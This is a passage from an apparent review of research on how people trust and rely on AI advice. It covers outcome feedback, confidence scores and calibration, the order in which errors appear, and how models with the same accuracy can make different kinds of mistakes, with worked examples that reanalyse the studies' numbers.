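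In a follow-up, *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019) tested 30 people with monitors that were 30 to 90 percent accurate. Trust rose when accuracy was above 70 percent and fell when it was below. Average trust already differed between the monitors after five glasses. This doesn't show that one person could judge a monitor from five glasses, because the averages combine 30 people's ratings and the monitors varied widely in accuracy.

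The 70 percent threshold matches the older break-even figure but measures something different. If half the glasses are faulty, someone who ignores the light gets about 50 percent right, so any monitor more than 50 percent accurate can help. A 60 percent monitor would lose people's trust even though they would do better by following it. Participants in both studies started with a perfect monitor, which may have raised their expectations of the others.

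Participants in the follow-up also failed to make full use of what they had learned. They followed the monitor at a rate of roughly 52 percent plus 0.47 times the accuracy they believed it had. Someone who correctly believed that a monitor was 70 percent accurate would follow it 85 percent of the time and get 64 percent right, compared with 70 percent for following it every time. With a monitor they correctly believed to be 30 percent accurate, they would follow it 66 percent of the time and get about 44 percent right, compared with 70 percent for doing the opposite of its advice every time.

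Feedback on outcomes can matter even more when the adviser is a persuasive chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38 percent for the accurate model and 48 percent for the inaccurate one, which was not a significant difference. Reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw evidence of errors, so feedback mainly protected them from inaccurate models.

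### Whether feedback improves decisions

Trust can change a lot without much change in accuracy. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Daehwan Ahn and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated the chance that a couple would go on a second date, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers randomized whether participants saw the real outcome after each couple and which of two kinds of explanation, if any, they saw.

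Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had a smaller, unreliable effect. But feedback reduced the error in people's final estimates by only 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, and by a non-significant 0.05 in the second.

One reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8 to 21 percent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3 to 7 percent. People also gave the AI less weight after its advice had made their previous estimate worse. The AI was more accurate than they were on average, so reacting to single bad outcomes this way made their estimates less accurate.

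Going past the AI's estimate can improve a person's score on the main measure in these experiments, absolute error, which is the distance between the estimate and an outcome of 0 or 100 percent. If the AI correctly gives a couple a 70 percent chance, an estimate of 100 has an expected absolute error of 30 points, while an estimate of 70 has an expected error of 42. The bonus used squared error, which makes 70 the best answer, so someone who overshot could score better on the main measure but earn less money. In the data, the benefit of advice fell off only when people moved at least twice the distance to the AI's estimate.

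### Early errors and first impressions

If early failures damage trust more than later ones, two people who see the same cases in different orders could end up with different levels of trust. Yu and colleagues found that a failure lowered trust less as people gained experience with a monitor, which gives some support to this idea.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, directly tested how the order of a model's right and wrong answers affects trust. Their 116 participants had either studied entomology at university for at least a year or knew little or nothing about it. Everyone saw the same 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, with labels from a simulated classifier that got 19 right and 21 wrong. Some people saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants had to judge the labels from their own knowledge,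 and they rated their trust after every five pictures.

Among people with training, those who saw the errors first reported lower average trust than every other group. This difference alone doesn't show that a bad start leaves a lasting impression, because someone who kept an exact tally of the classifier's record would also have lower average trust when the wrong labels came first. At the eight points where people gave ratings, the classifier's running accuracy averages 80 percent with the right labels first and 17 percent with the wrong labels first.

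The size of the change in ratings is a better clue. The classifier's running accuracy fell from 100 to 47.5 percent when right labels came first and rose from 0 to 47.5 percent when errors came first, so ratings that tracked it exactly would have changed by similar amounts. Trained people who started with right labels changed their ratings significantly more than those who started with errors, which suggests that trust fell easily and recovered poorly. Novices kept trusting the classifier in both orders, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to the novices' inability to spot its errors. The study measured trust ratings, so it can't show whether a bad start leads to worse decisions. It also used an extreme order that few real users would meet.

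People can misjudge a model's accuracy even when they can check every answer. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people 40 photographs of cats and dogs, labelled by a classifier that was 70 or 95 percent accurate. People underestimated its accuracy when the areas highlighted to explain its labels covered mostly background or nondescript patches of fur.

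Experimenters can reduce order effects by shuffling the cases separately for each person. They can also spread the errors evenly, as Yu and colleagues did in 2019 by giving each monitor a fixed number of errors in every ten glasses. This makes the monitors easier to compare, but a short run then reflects a monitor's overall accuracy more closely than it would in real use.

### Learning and complementarity

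Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that experiments rarely find complementarity because they give people little chance to learn. They reanalysed 370 effect sizes from the 74 studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 98 of the effect sizes came from the ten studies that gave feedback.

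Each effect size (Hedges' g) is the performance of the human–AI pair minus that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the pair outperformed both, which is called complementarity.

| Experimental conditions | Effect sizes | Estimated g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
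| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is the negative one for explanations without feedback. Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) when people had explanations, but there was no good evidence that it made a difference when they didn't. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can use outcomes to learn how reliable the AI is.

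The evidence for this plausible idea is thin. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, so those with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues accounted for other study characteristics one at a time, but the 24 effect sizes for explanations with feedback come from only four studies. In their experiments, Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned both feedback and explanations, and found no significant interaction between the two in either weight of advice or accuracy. This is better evidence about short runs, although ten scored couples may be too few for people to learn how to use an explanation.

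The reanalysis may also underestimate learning, because most studies report only an average over early and late cases. In three datasets that recorded each trial, Berger and colleagues found that people followed a better-performing AI more over time, but only when they had informative signals.

g can be negative even when the AI helped people, because a pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The reanalysis therefore gives little direct evidence about break-even accuracy. Feedback would lower the break-even accuracy if it helped people tell right advice from wrong.

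### When outcomes arrive late or never

Many real decisions give no quick feedback. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender eventually sees the model's mistaken approvals but not its mistaken rejections, so even a long record can be misleading about the model's accuracy.

Delay also makes it harder to work out which advice was bad. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played games in which AI agents made recommendations at each decision point. The final score in such a game reflects many decisions, so a player who loses may blame the wrong adviser. Designers can help by recording each recommendation, the user's own first answer and the final decision, then matching these records with outcomes as they become known.

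Like Yin and colleagues, Lu and Yin recommend letting people practise on past cases with known outcomes and see how they did. This can help because someone who learns that they are often wrong when they feel sure has a reason to stop judging the model by whether it agrees with them. Twenty practice cases are enough to reveal serious overconfidence. Users should also see the model's score on several hundred cases, since a single summary score outweighed the effect of agreement in the second experiment.

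If the outcomes will never be known, independent experts can judge a random sample of cases, including those the model rejected. The model's own predictions cannot replace these judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learning to identify a type of cell called a blast made their own judgments and then saw an AI's predictions instead of the true cell types. They had read that the AI was about 94 percent accurate. Such predictions may help people improve their own judgment, but cannot show them where the AI is wrong, because that would mean checking the AI's predictions against themselves.

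Designers can also explain the model's prediction when it disagrees with a confident user, as Lu and Yin suggest, so that the user has more than the disagreement to judge the prediction by. Lu and Yin also suggest building expert knowledge into models so that the models agree with people more often when people are confident and right. This would remove some of the model's obvious mistakes without training it to repeat users' mistakes.

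## Showing confidence case by case or accuracy overall

People learn mainly how often a model is right overall from seeing a run of outcomes. A stated accuracy figure gives them the same kind of information. Neither helps them much in deciding which of the model's predictions to accept, which is what confidence scores are meant to help with.

Suppose two models are each right on 75 percent of cases. The flat model gives every prediction a confidence score of 75 percent. The mixed model gives half of its predictions a score of 95 percent and the other half 55 percent, and the predictions in each half are right that often. Suppose also that a user working alone is right on 65 percent of the cases in each half and makes errors independently of the model. When the user and the model disagree, the best choice is the answer from whichever is more likely to be right on that case.

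| What the user does | Accuracy with the flat model | Accuracy with the mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows the model | 65% | 65% |
| Always follows the model | 75% | 75% |
| Follows it only when its score is above 65% | 75% | 80% |

A well-informed user never has a reason to overrule the flat model. With the mixed model, the user should overrule every prediction with a score of 55 percent. In 200 cases, 100 predictions have that score, and the user and the model disagree on about 48 of them. The user is right on 29 of these and the model on 19, so keeping their own answers gives the user ten more correct answers, or five percentage points of accuracy over the 200 cases.

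Confidence scores can also make a model useful to someone more accurate than it is. A user who gets 90 percent right alone should ignore the flat model, but could accept the predictions that the mixed model scores at 95 percent and get 92.5 percent right overall. Good confidence scores can therefore lower the break-even accuracy to well below the user's unaided accuracy. A user who performs at chance gains nothing from the scores, because the best policy is to follow either model every time.

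### Calibration and what goes wrong without it

A model is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often predictions with those scores are right. Both models in the example are perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't make scores useful. Right predictions must also tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* measures this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The flat model's AUC is 0.5, the same as for random scores, and the mixed model's is 0.77.

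Confidence scores that rank cases correctly can still mislead users if they are poorly calibrated. If the mixed model displayed 99 and 75 percent instead of 95 and 55, a user who believed the scores would always follow it and get 75 percent of cases right instead of 80. If it displayed 60 and 52 percent, the same user would never follow it and would stay at 65 percent.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 126 people who had to choose which of three cities a photograph showed. The AI was 70 percent accurate for everyone, but its average confidence differed between groups:

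| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People did about five points worse with an overconfident or underconfident AI than with a well-calibrated one, though the advice still helped all three groups. Only 29 percent of people with the underconfident AI and 26 percent with the overconfident one noticed the poor calibration.

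In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI recognised the problem. But they lost trust in its predictions, even though these were as accurate as before, and their decisions did not improve significantly. It seems better to correct the confidence scores before anyone sees them. Developers can often do this without retraining the model, for example by Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to the observed rate of correct predictions.

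People can make some of this correction themselves if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence score whether its answer was right. The question was which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, but the colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. They got feedback after each of 50 trials.

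| Confidence scores | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well to confidence scores that were too high or too low. Reversed scores contained just as much information, but 44 percent of the people who saw them were still at or below 60 percent accuracy over the last twenty trials. So people with regular feedback can use badly calibrated scores as long as a higher score still means the answer is more likely to be right. But the experiment made learning unusually easy, because an ideal observer could have judged 97 percent of the answers correctly from the scores alone. Real scores rarely separate right answers from wrong ones that well.

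### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Zhang and colleagues used an income task in which the model was 75 percent accurate and the 72 workers were 65 percent accurate. The model's confidence scores were well calibrated. After giving an answer, workers chose between that answer and the model's. Half of them saw the confidence scores, worded as how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar individuals. Separately, half saw the model's prediction, while the others decided whether to use it without seeing it.

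Workers who saw no confidence scores switched to the model about equally often at every confidence level, so they were not identifying its less certain predictions on their own. Workers who saw scores switched more often when the score was above 80 percent, but scores between 50 and 80 percent made little difference. The pattern was the same for workers who could not see the prediction. In a second experiment, explanations replaced the scores and had no such effect.

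Yet showing the scores did not significantly improve team accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think this is because workers and the model found the same cases hard. The workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, even where the model was only slightly better than chance. A low score gave them good reason to doubt the model, but they had no better answer. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the model already, so there were few mistakes to correct.

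Suppose the mixed model's user gets 75 percent right on the model's high-confidence cases and 55 percent on its low-confidence cases, instead of 65 percent on both. Following the model every time still gives 75 percent accuracy, but now no rule based on the scores can do better. The five-point advantage disappears, even though the user's average accuracy and the model's scores are unchanged.

Scores could still help people who would otherwise follow the model too rarely. If the scores raised this user's switch rate on high-confidence cases from 50 to 80 percent, team accuracy would rise from 70 to 73 percent. Detecting a three-point gain with 80 percent power takes about 3,500 decisions in each group, even if every decision is independent. Zhang and colleagues had 1,440 decisions with scores and 1,440 without, so they could easily have missed this gain.

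The scores were no more useful to the workers who knew that their model had no data on marital status, perhaps because one extra attribute gave these workers too small an advantage.

In the *Beyond Accuracy* experiment, people watched dots in four colours and chose the most common colour, which always had 150 dots while the others had 100 each. Every case was therefore about equally difficult, which avoided the problem of the AI's confidence being low on the same cases that people find hard. Each participant did 100 trials and saw the right answer after each one.

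| AI accuracy | AUC of its scores | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Expected from ideal use of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column shows the final accuracy that the paper's formula predicts for someone who is equally sure of every answer. People's actual accuracy came close to this prediction and slightly exceeded it in the first row, which is possible because people are surer of some answers than others. With AI accuracy fixed at 66 percent, more informative scores raised final accuracy by 11 points. The 55 percent accurate AI with excellent scores also helped people significantly more than the 66 percent accurate AIs with AUCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89.

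There were only 21 to 23 people in each group, but the pattern is consistent. It also shows that people can use confidence scores well when the scores are informative, they and the model make errors on different cases, and they get feedback. Real models vary in how informative their scores are. Across 102 variants of older open-weight language models, such as Llama 2, the correlation between accuracy and AUC on a reading test was 0.84. More accurate models usually have more informative scores, but some models with low accuracy had high AUCs.

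### Confidence scores alongside accuracy figures

Many systems could display a stated accuracy and a confidence score together. Rechkemmer and Yin tested how people combine them, using the speed-dating task and 1,224 online workers. They varied three things, each with two levels, which made eight groups:

- The confidence scores were all between 50 and 80 percent, or all between 80 and 100 percent.
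- The stated accuracy was 60 or 90 percent.
- The observed accuracy on the first twenty profiles was 55 or 95 percent.

After the first 20 profiles, workers saw their own score and the model's. On the next 20, all eight groups saw the same yes-or-no predictions, 16 of which were right. After each profile, workers also estimated the chance that the model's prediction was correct.

Before the feedback, higher confidence scores raised workers' belief in the predictions of the 55 percent accurate model by 7 points, but had no reliable effect on how often workers followed them. A stated accuracy of 90 percent instead of 60 raised belief by less than 3 points, but raised the switch fraction by 5.5. After the feedback, the effects in standard deviations were:

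| Measure | Higher confidence scores | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They described the confidence score to workers as the chance the model "believes" its prediction has of being correct. Zhang and colleagues used a count out of ten, which sounds more like a track record, and this may be one reason their scores affected switching. The effect on belief in Rechkemmer and Yin's study may come partly from anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, because workers reported their belief shortly after reading the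 confidence score and on the same scale from 0 to 1.

The two experiments also made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues showed each worker scores from 50 to 100 percent, so workers could compare one case with another. Rechkemmer and Yin showed each worker only low scores or only high ones, so they compared people who saw a generally confident model with people who saw a generally unconfident one. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people use scores to choose between cases.

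Ignoring the scores after the feedback may also have been sensible, because half of the eight groups had just seen scores that didn't match the model's accuracy. In two groups, a model with scores above 80 percent got only 55 percent right, and in another two, a model with scores below 80 percent got 95 percent right. Rechkemmer and Yin accept that workers may have concluded that the scores were badly calibrated, but warn that twenty cases are too few to judge calibration well.

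### Confident accusations

In the lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues, a detector's confidence seemed to make people less willing to follow its verdicts. The 373 participants judged statements about events such as car accidents with help from an invented detector, whose stated accuracy was 54 or 89 percent. Each verdict appeared on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), at one of five levels of confidence, and participants answered on the same scale.

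The more confident the accurate detector was that a statement was a lie, the further participants moved from its verdict. Loconte and colleagues had expected participants to stay closer to the detector's verdicts when it was more confident. On average, participants placed statements 19 points closer to "true" than the detector did when it indicated a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it indicated the truth.

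Part of this result follows from how the scale works. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered 0 would be about 45 points from its most confident verdicts and 5 from its least confident ones. They would seem to reject confident verdicts most strongly without having reacted to confidence. The detector's scores averaged about 25 points from the middle, so the typical answer was around −5 after an accusation and 19 after a truthful verdict. Participants apparently gave less extreme answers than the detector and leaned towards believing people, a well-known tendency in lie detection. These two tendencies could produce much of the pattern even if participants didn't dislike confidence.

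Loconte and colleagues also reported a three-way interaction, in which the effect of confidence depended on both the verdict and the detector's accuracy. The interaction was no longer significant when they included the 120 people they had excluded, so the evidence that people respond to confidence differently with a good detector than with a poor one is not robust.

To measure how well judgments separated truths from lies, they used the AUC in a different way, as the chance that a true statement gets a more truthful rating than a lie:

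| Stated accuracy | AUC of the detector alone | AUC of people with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The difference for the weak detector was not significant. People with the strong detector did much worse than the detector alone. They probably still did much better than they would have without it, since unaided people are close to chance at this task, but the experiment had no unaided group to confirm this. Overconfidence may partly explain why they did worse than the detector. Even participants with the 89 percent accurate detector tended to rate themselves slightly better than it at spotting lies, and those who rated themselves higher moved further from its verdicts.

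### Ignored warnings

Low confidence scores don't always protect people from bad advice. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults tell similar animals apart and judge which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. They chose the cases so half of the model's recommendations were wrong. For some cases, participants could or had to watch short videos about the model, including one that showed its output for that case.

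Some wrong animal recommendations came with very low, nearly equal probabilities for both animals. Participants followed 72 percent of these, compared with 85 percent of wrong recommendations that looked normal. Watching the video of the model's output tended to make people with weaker math skills follow these suspicious recommendations more and people with stronger math skills less, but only one of these differences was significant.

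These probabilities were harder to interpret than an ordinary confidence score. The model spread its probability over 1,000 categories, so it might give 2 percent to a beaver and 1 percent to a marmot. If the animal must be one of the two, these figures imply a 67 percent chance of a beaver. A reader might take the 2 percent as a severe warning or might not know how to interpret it. A designer should rescale such numbers to the user's options.

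The model's advice also made participants less accurate on average. Unaided, they got 59 percent of the animals right. With advice, they got 91 percent right when it was correct and 22 percent right when it was wrong, for an average of 56 percent. On the crowds, the average fell from 72 to 63 percent. By the earlier formula, the break-even accuracy is about 53 percent for the animals and 66 percent for the crowds. It is higher for the crowds mainly because people were better at judging them without advice. Participants also had little chance to detect the problem, because they got no feedback on these cases and the accuracies given in the videos, 72 to 93 percent, were measured on other images.

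### When the model's confidence becomes the user's

Following whoever is more likely to be right works only if people can judge their own accuracy reasonably well. Confidence scores may interfere with that judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to make income predictions in three blocks of 40. They worked alone in the first and third blocks and with an AI in the second. The AI's accuracy and average confidence were both 80 percent, while people alone were 64 percent accurate.

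In the second block, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, although their accuracy did not change. Some of the shift remained when they no longer had the AI. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. In the first block, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate, but this relationship was no longer significant in the later blocks.

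Feedback after each case weakened the shift in participants' confidence toward the AI's. Their confidence was still significantly closer to the AI's in the third block than in the first when they got no feedback, but not when they did. No participants did the second block without an AI, so practice may account for part of the change.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a similar effect from case to case. People were 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI was more certain. The AI's certainty accounted for about four times as much of the variation in their confidence as the correctness of its advice did.

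People act on their own confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each one-point rise in participants' confidence before they saw the AI's advice lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting answer by 42 percent. Relying on confidence in this way is sensible only if people are right more often when they feel sure. About 50 percent of participants' final answers were right, although they had read that the AI was about 76 percent accurate. If people give an answer and a confidence rating before they see the AI's score for a case, that score can't influence either, though scores from earlier cases still may.

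### Choosing what to show

An overall accuracy figure is enough when the best policy is the same for every case, such as when users' own accuracy is close to chance or the model's confidence scores barely separate right predictions from wrong ones. The figure also helps people decide whether to use a model at all. Confidence scores are worth adding when they vary, are well calibrated, and are low on cases where users sometimes know better than the model. If users and the model struggle with the same cases, a low score is more useful as a signal to gather more information or ask someone else than as a reason for users to rely on their own judgment.

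A display can also combine case-by-case confidence with overall accuracy by giving the model's record for predictions with similar scores, such as "right on 55 of the last 100 cases like this". People may take this record more seriously than an estimate because it is closer to a fact. Plain numbers also seem safer than vague caution. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate.

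Checking a model's accuracy at each confidence level takes more data than checking its overall accuracy. With 500 held-out cases, an overall accuracy of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the same cases fall evenly into five confidence bands, a band with 55 percent accuracy has a margin of about 10 points. That is too wide to tell whether a user who is right 60 percent of the time should follow the model in that band.

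An experiment that compares showing confidence scores with showing an overall accuracy figure should use the same predictions for both and let each participant see a wide range of scores. It should also measure participants' unaided accuracy within each confidence band. Zhang and colleagues measured this, which let them see that their workers were no more accurate than the model on its least confident cases.

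## Varying the kind of error at the same accuracy

Two models with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Suppose that two email assistants highlight requests for a meeting. Both go through the same 100 emails, of which 20 contain a request, and each is right about 90 of them:

| | High-recall assistant | High-precision assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 18 | 12 |
| Requests missed | 2 | 8 |
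| Other emails highlighted (false alarms) | 8 | 2 |
| Other emails left alone | 72 | 78 |
| Precision | 69% | 86% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

Precision is the share of highlighted emails that really contain a request, and recall is the share of requests that the assistant highlights.

A user of the high-recall assistant looks at 26 highlighted emails and dismisses eight. A user of the high-precision assistant dismisses only two, but must read the 86 unhighlighted emails to find the eight requests it missed. If a false alarm takes the user one unit of effort and a miss takes k units, the total is 8 + 2k with the high-recall assistant and 2 + 8k with the high-precision assistant. The high-recall assistant is better whenever a miss takes more effort than a false alarm.

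The difference is larger when the things people are looking for are rare. In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, Berry (2026) argues that recall then matters much more than precision for tools that search the documents behind critical computer systems. Suppose 10 sentences out of 1,000 are relevant. A tool that returns 50 sentences, including all 10, classifies 960 of the 1,000 correctly, with a precision of only 20 percent. A tool that returns only five sentences, all relevant, classifies 995 correctly. The second tool is more accurate, but its user still has to read the 995 sentences it didn't return to find the five it missed.

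### A meeting assistant that is right half the time

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested how people react to the two kinds of error. They built a copy of the Outlook email page with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar, with date and time already filled in. When the assistant missed a request, the user had to schedule the meeting by hand.

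In pretests, people expected the assistant to be about 75 percent accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues set its accuracy at 50 percent so that it would disappoint most users. They recruited 400 crowd workers, of whom 325 passed the attention checks, and each worker handled 20 emails with one of two versions:

| | High-recall version | High-precision version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests found | 5 | 5 |
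| Requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Other emails left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Precision | 38% | 71% |
| Recall | 71% | 38% |
| Average perceived accuracy after use | 71% | 58% |
| Average acceptance after use (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Acceptance combines answers to five questions, such as whether people would use the assistant or recommend it. Both differences are significant and the opposite of what Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted. They based their prediction on a common belief among practitioners that users mind false alarms more than misses.

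They explain the preference by the effort needed to correct each error. A user can ignore a wrong highlight, but when a highlight is missing, they have to read the email more carefully and enter the meeting manually. They expect the preference to reverse for a film recommender, because users notice a bad suggestion but not a good film that the system failed to suggest.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate this effect. The 20 emails contained 13 meeting requests in the high-precision version and seven in the high-recall version. People with the high-precision version therefore had almost twice as many meetings to schedule, which may have lowered their ratings regardless of which kind of mistake the assistant made.

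The accuracy question may also have favoured the high-recall version, because its scale ran from never to always correctly detecting meetings. A participant who read this literally would report the assistant's recall, which was 71 percent in the high-recall version and 38 percent in the other. The wording can't explain the difference in acceptance, though, because the acceptance questions did not mention detecting meetings.

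### Preparing people for mistakes

Kocielnik and colleagues also tested three ways of setting expectations before people used the assistant:

- An accuracy indicator, which was a gauge showing 50 percent.
- An explanation with four example sentences, showing how likely the assistant considered each one to be a meeting request.
- A slider that ran from fewer detections, with some requests missed, to more detections, with some false alarms.

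In a preliminary study with 116 people after exclusions, each technique had its intended effect. People who saw the gauge expected 68 percent accuracy on average, compared with 79 percent for those who didn't, both well above the 50 percent shown on the gauge. The examples raised people's rating of their own understanding from 5.4 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and the slider raised their sense of control from 4.7 to 5.6.

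In the main experiment, the techniques increased acceptance only for the high-precision version. Its acceptance averaged 5.23 among people who had seen one of the techniques and 4.56 among those who had seen none. The techniques made no significant difference to acceptance of the high-recall version, which had already come close to meeting people's expectations.

Of the individual techniques, only the slider had a clearly significant effect. Acceptance of the high-precision version fell by 0.2 points during use among people who had seen the slider, compared with 0.8 points among people who had seen none of the techniques. These groups had only about 20 people each, and no technique did significantly better than another. The slider apparently did not change which version people received, so feeling in control may have been enough to produce the effect.

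The techniques made people more willing to accept a disappointing assistant but had no significant effect on how accurately or quickly they handled their emails.

### The same alarm with different consequences

An earlier survey, *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015), gives clearer evidence that the consequences of an error affect which errors people prefer. It asked 50 people to imagine applications that made different numbers of mistakes. For example, an electricity monitor might correctly report eight of ten uses of a clothes dryer, miss the other two, and wrongly report the dryer twice when another appliance was running. For each application, the survey used 16 combinations of precision and recall, from 50 to 100 percent, and people rated whether they would find the accuracy acceptable.

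Kay and colleagues then estimated how much weight people gave to precision (P) and recall (R). The measure that best fitted the ratings was a weighted geometric mean:

score = P^α × R^(1 − α)

At α = 0 only recall counts, at α = 1 only precision counts, and at 0.5 they count equally.

| Application | α |
|---|---|
| Burglar alarm that sends the owner a text message | 0.36 |
| Rain forecast | 0.46 |
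| Electricity monitor | 0.49 |
| Tracker for finding colleagues at work | 0.49 |
| Burglar alarm that calls the police | 0.53 |

The rain forecast comes from a second survey, of 22 people in Seattle. The estimates for the rain forecast, the electricity monitor, the tracker and the police alarm are all compatible with equal weights.

The two burglar alarms had the same precision and recall, and differed only in whether they sent a text message or called the police. A false call to the police is a more serious nuisance than a false text, and people gave precision significantly more weight for the police alarm. Suppose one alarm has 70 percent precision and 90 percent recall, and another has the reverse. By the formula, the first scores 0.82 and the second 0.77 if they send texts. If they call the police, the scores are 0.79 and 0.80, so the preference for the first alarm disappears.

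These people were reacting to imagined systems. Respondents to the weather survey also rated forecasts they really used. They were more lenient towards those, and their ratings varied less with accuracy. The survey may therefore exaggerate how much the mix of errors matters to people when they use a real system.

### Whether the kind of error changes decisions

People may prefer an AI that makes one kind of error without making better decisions with its help. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) measured the decisions themselves. Their 58 participants were players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains. The players judged whether the blood in each vessel was flowing or stalled.

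Players first practised on 20 videos and judged 40 without help. They then judged 40 with a simulated AI's recommendation and feedback on the right answer, and a final 40 with the recommendation but no feedback. Half of the vessels were stalled at every stage. The AI was always 75 percent accurate, but its mistakes differed between groups:

| AI's errors | Stalled vessels it got right | Flowing vessels it got right | Players' accuracy alone | Players' accuracy with the AI | Wrong advice players agreed with |
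|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 72% | 44% |
| Mostly missed stalls | 55% | 95% | 66% | 72% | 52% |
| Mostly false alarms | 95% | 55% | 68% | 77% | 32% |

The AI improved players' accuracy overall, but the mix of errors made no significant difference. The experiment had so few players that it could easily have missed a real difference.

The earlier formula also predicts no difference if people switch to the AI's answer equally often in all disagreements. For both stalled and flowing vessels, the gain is then the switch rate multiplied by the AI's lead over the person. Players with the false-alarm-prone AI were right alone on 59 percent of stalled vessels and 77 percent of flowing ones, so the AI was 36 points ahead of them on stalled vessels and 22 points behind on flowing ones. Its average lead is 7 points, the difference between its overall accuracy of 75 percent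 and the players' 68 percent. Changing the mix of errors at the same accuracy shifts gains and losses between the two kinds of vessel but leaves the total the same.

The mix of errors matters if people can take the AI's help where they are weak and ignore it where they are strong. There are some signs that players did this. With the false-alarm-prone AI, their accuracy on stalled vessels rose from 59 to 72 percent. If they had switched to the AI's answer in a third of all disagreements, their accuracy on flowing vessels should have fallen by about 7 points. Instead it rose from 77 to 81 percent, though this change was not significant. Practice may account for part of both increases, because no group judged the final videos without the AI.

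Inkpen and colleagues also point out that players were less likely to agree with wrong advice from the AI prone to false alarms than from the one prone to missing stalls. Most of this difference would have arisen even if players had ignored both AIs, because players working alone rarely mistook a flowing vessel for a stalled one but often missed stalls. Their unaided accuracy implies that they would have agreed by coincidence with about 25 percent of the first AI's mistakes and 42 percent of the second's. They actually agreed with 32 and 52 percent, so each AI's advice led players to accept only a few more of its mistakes.

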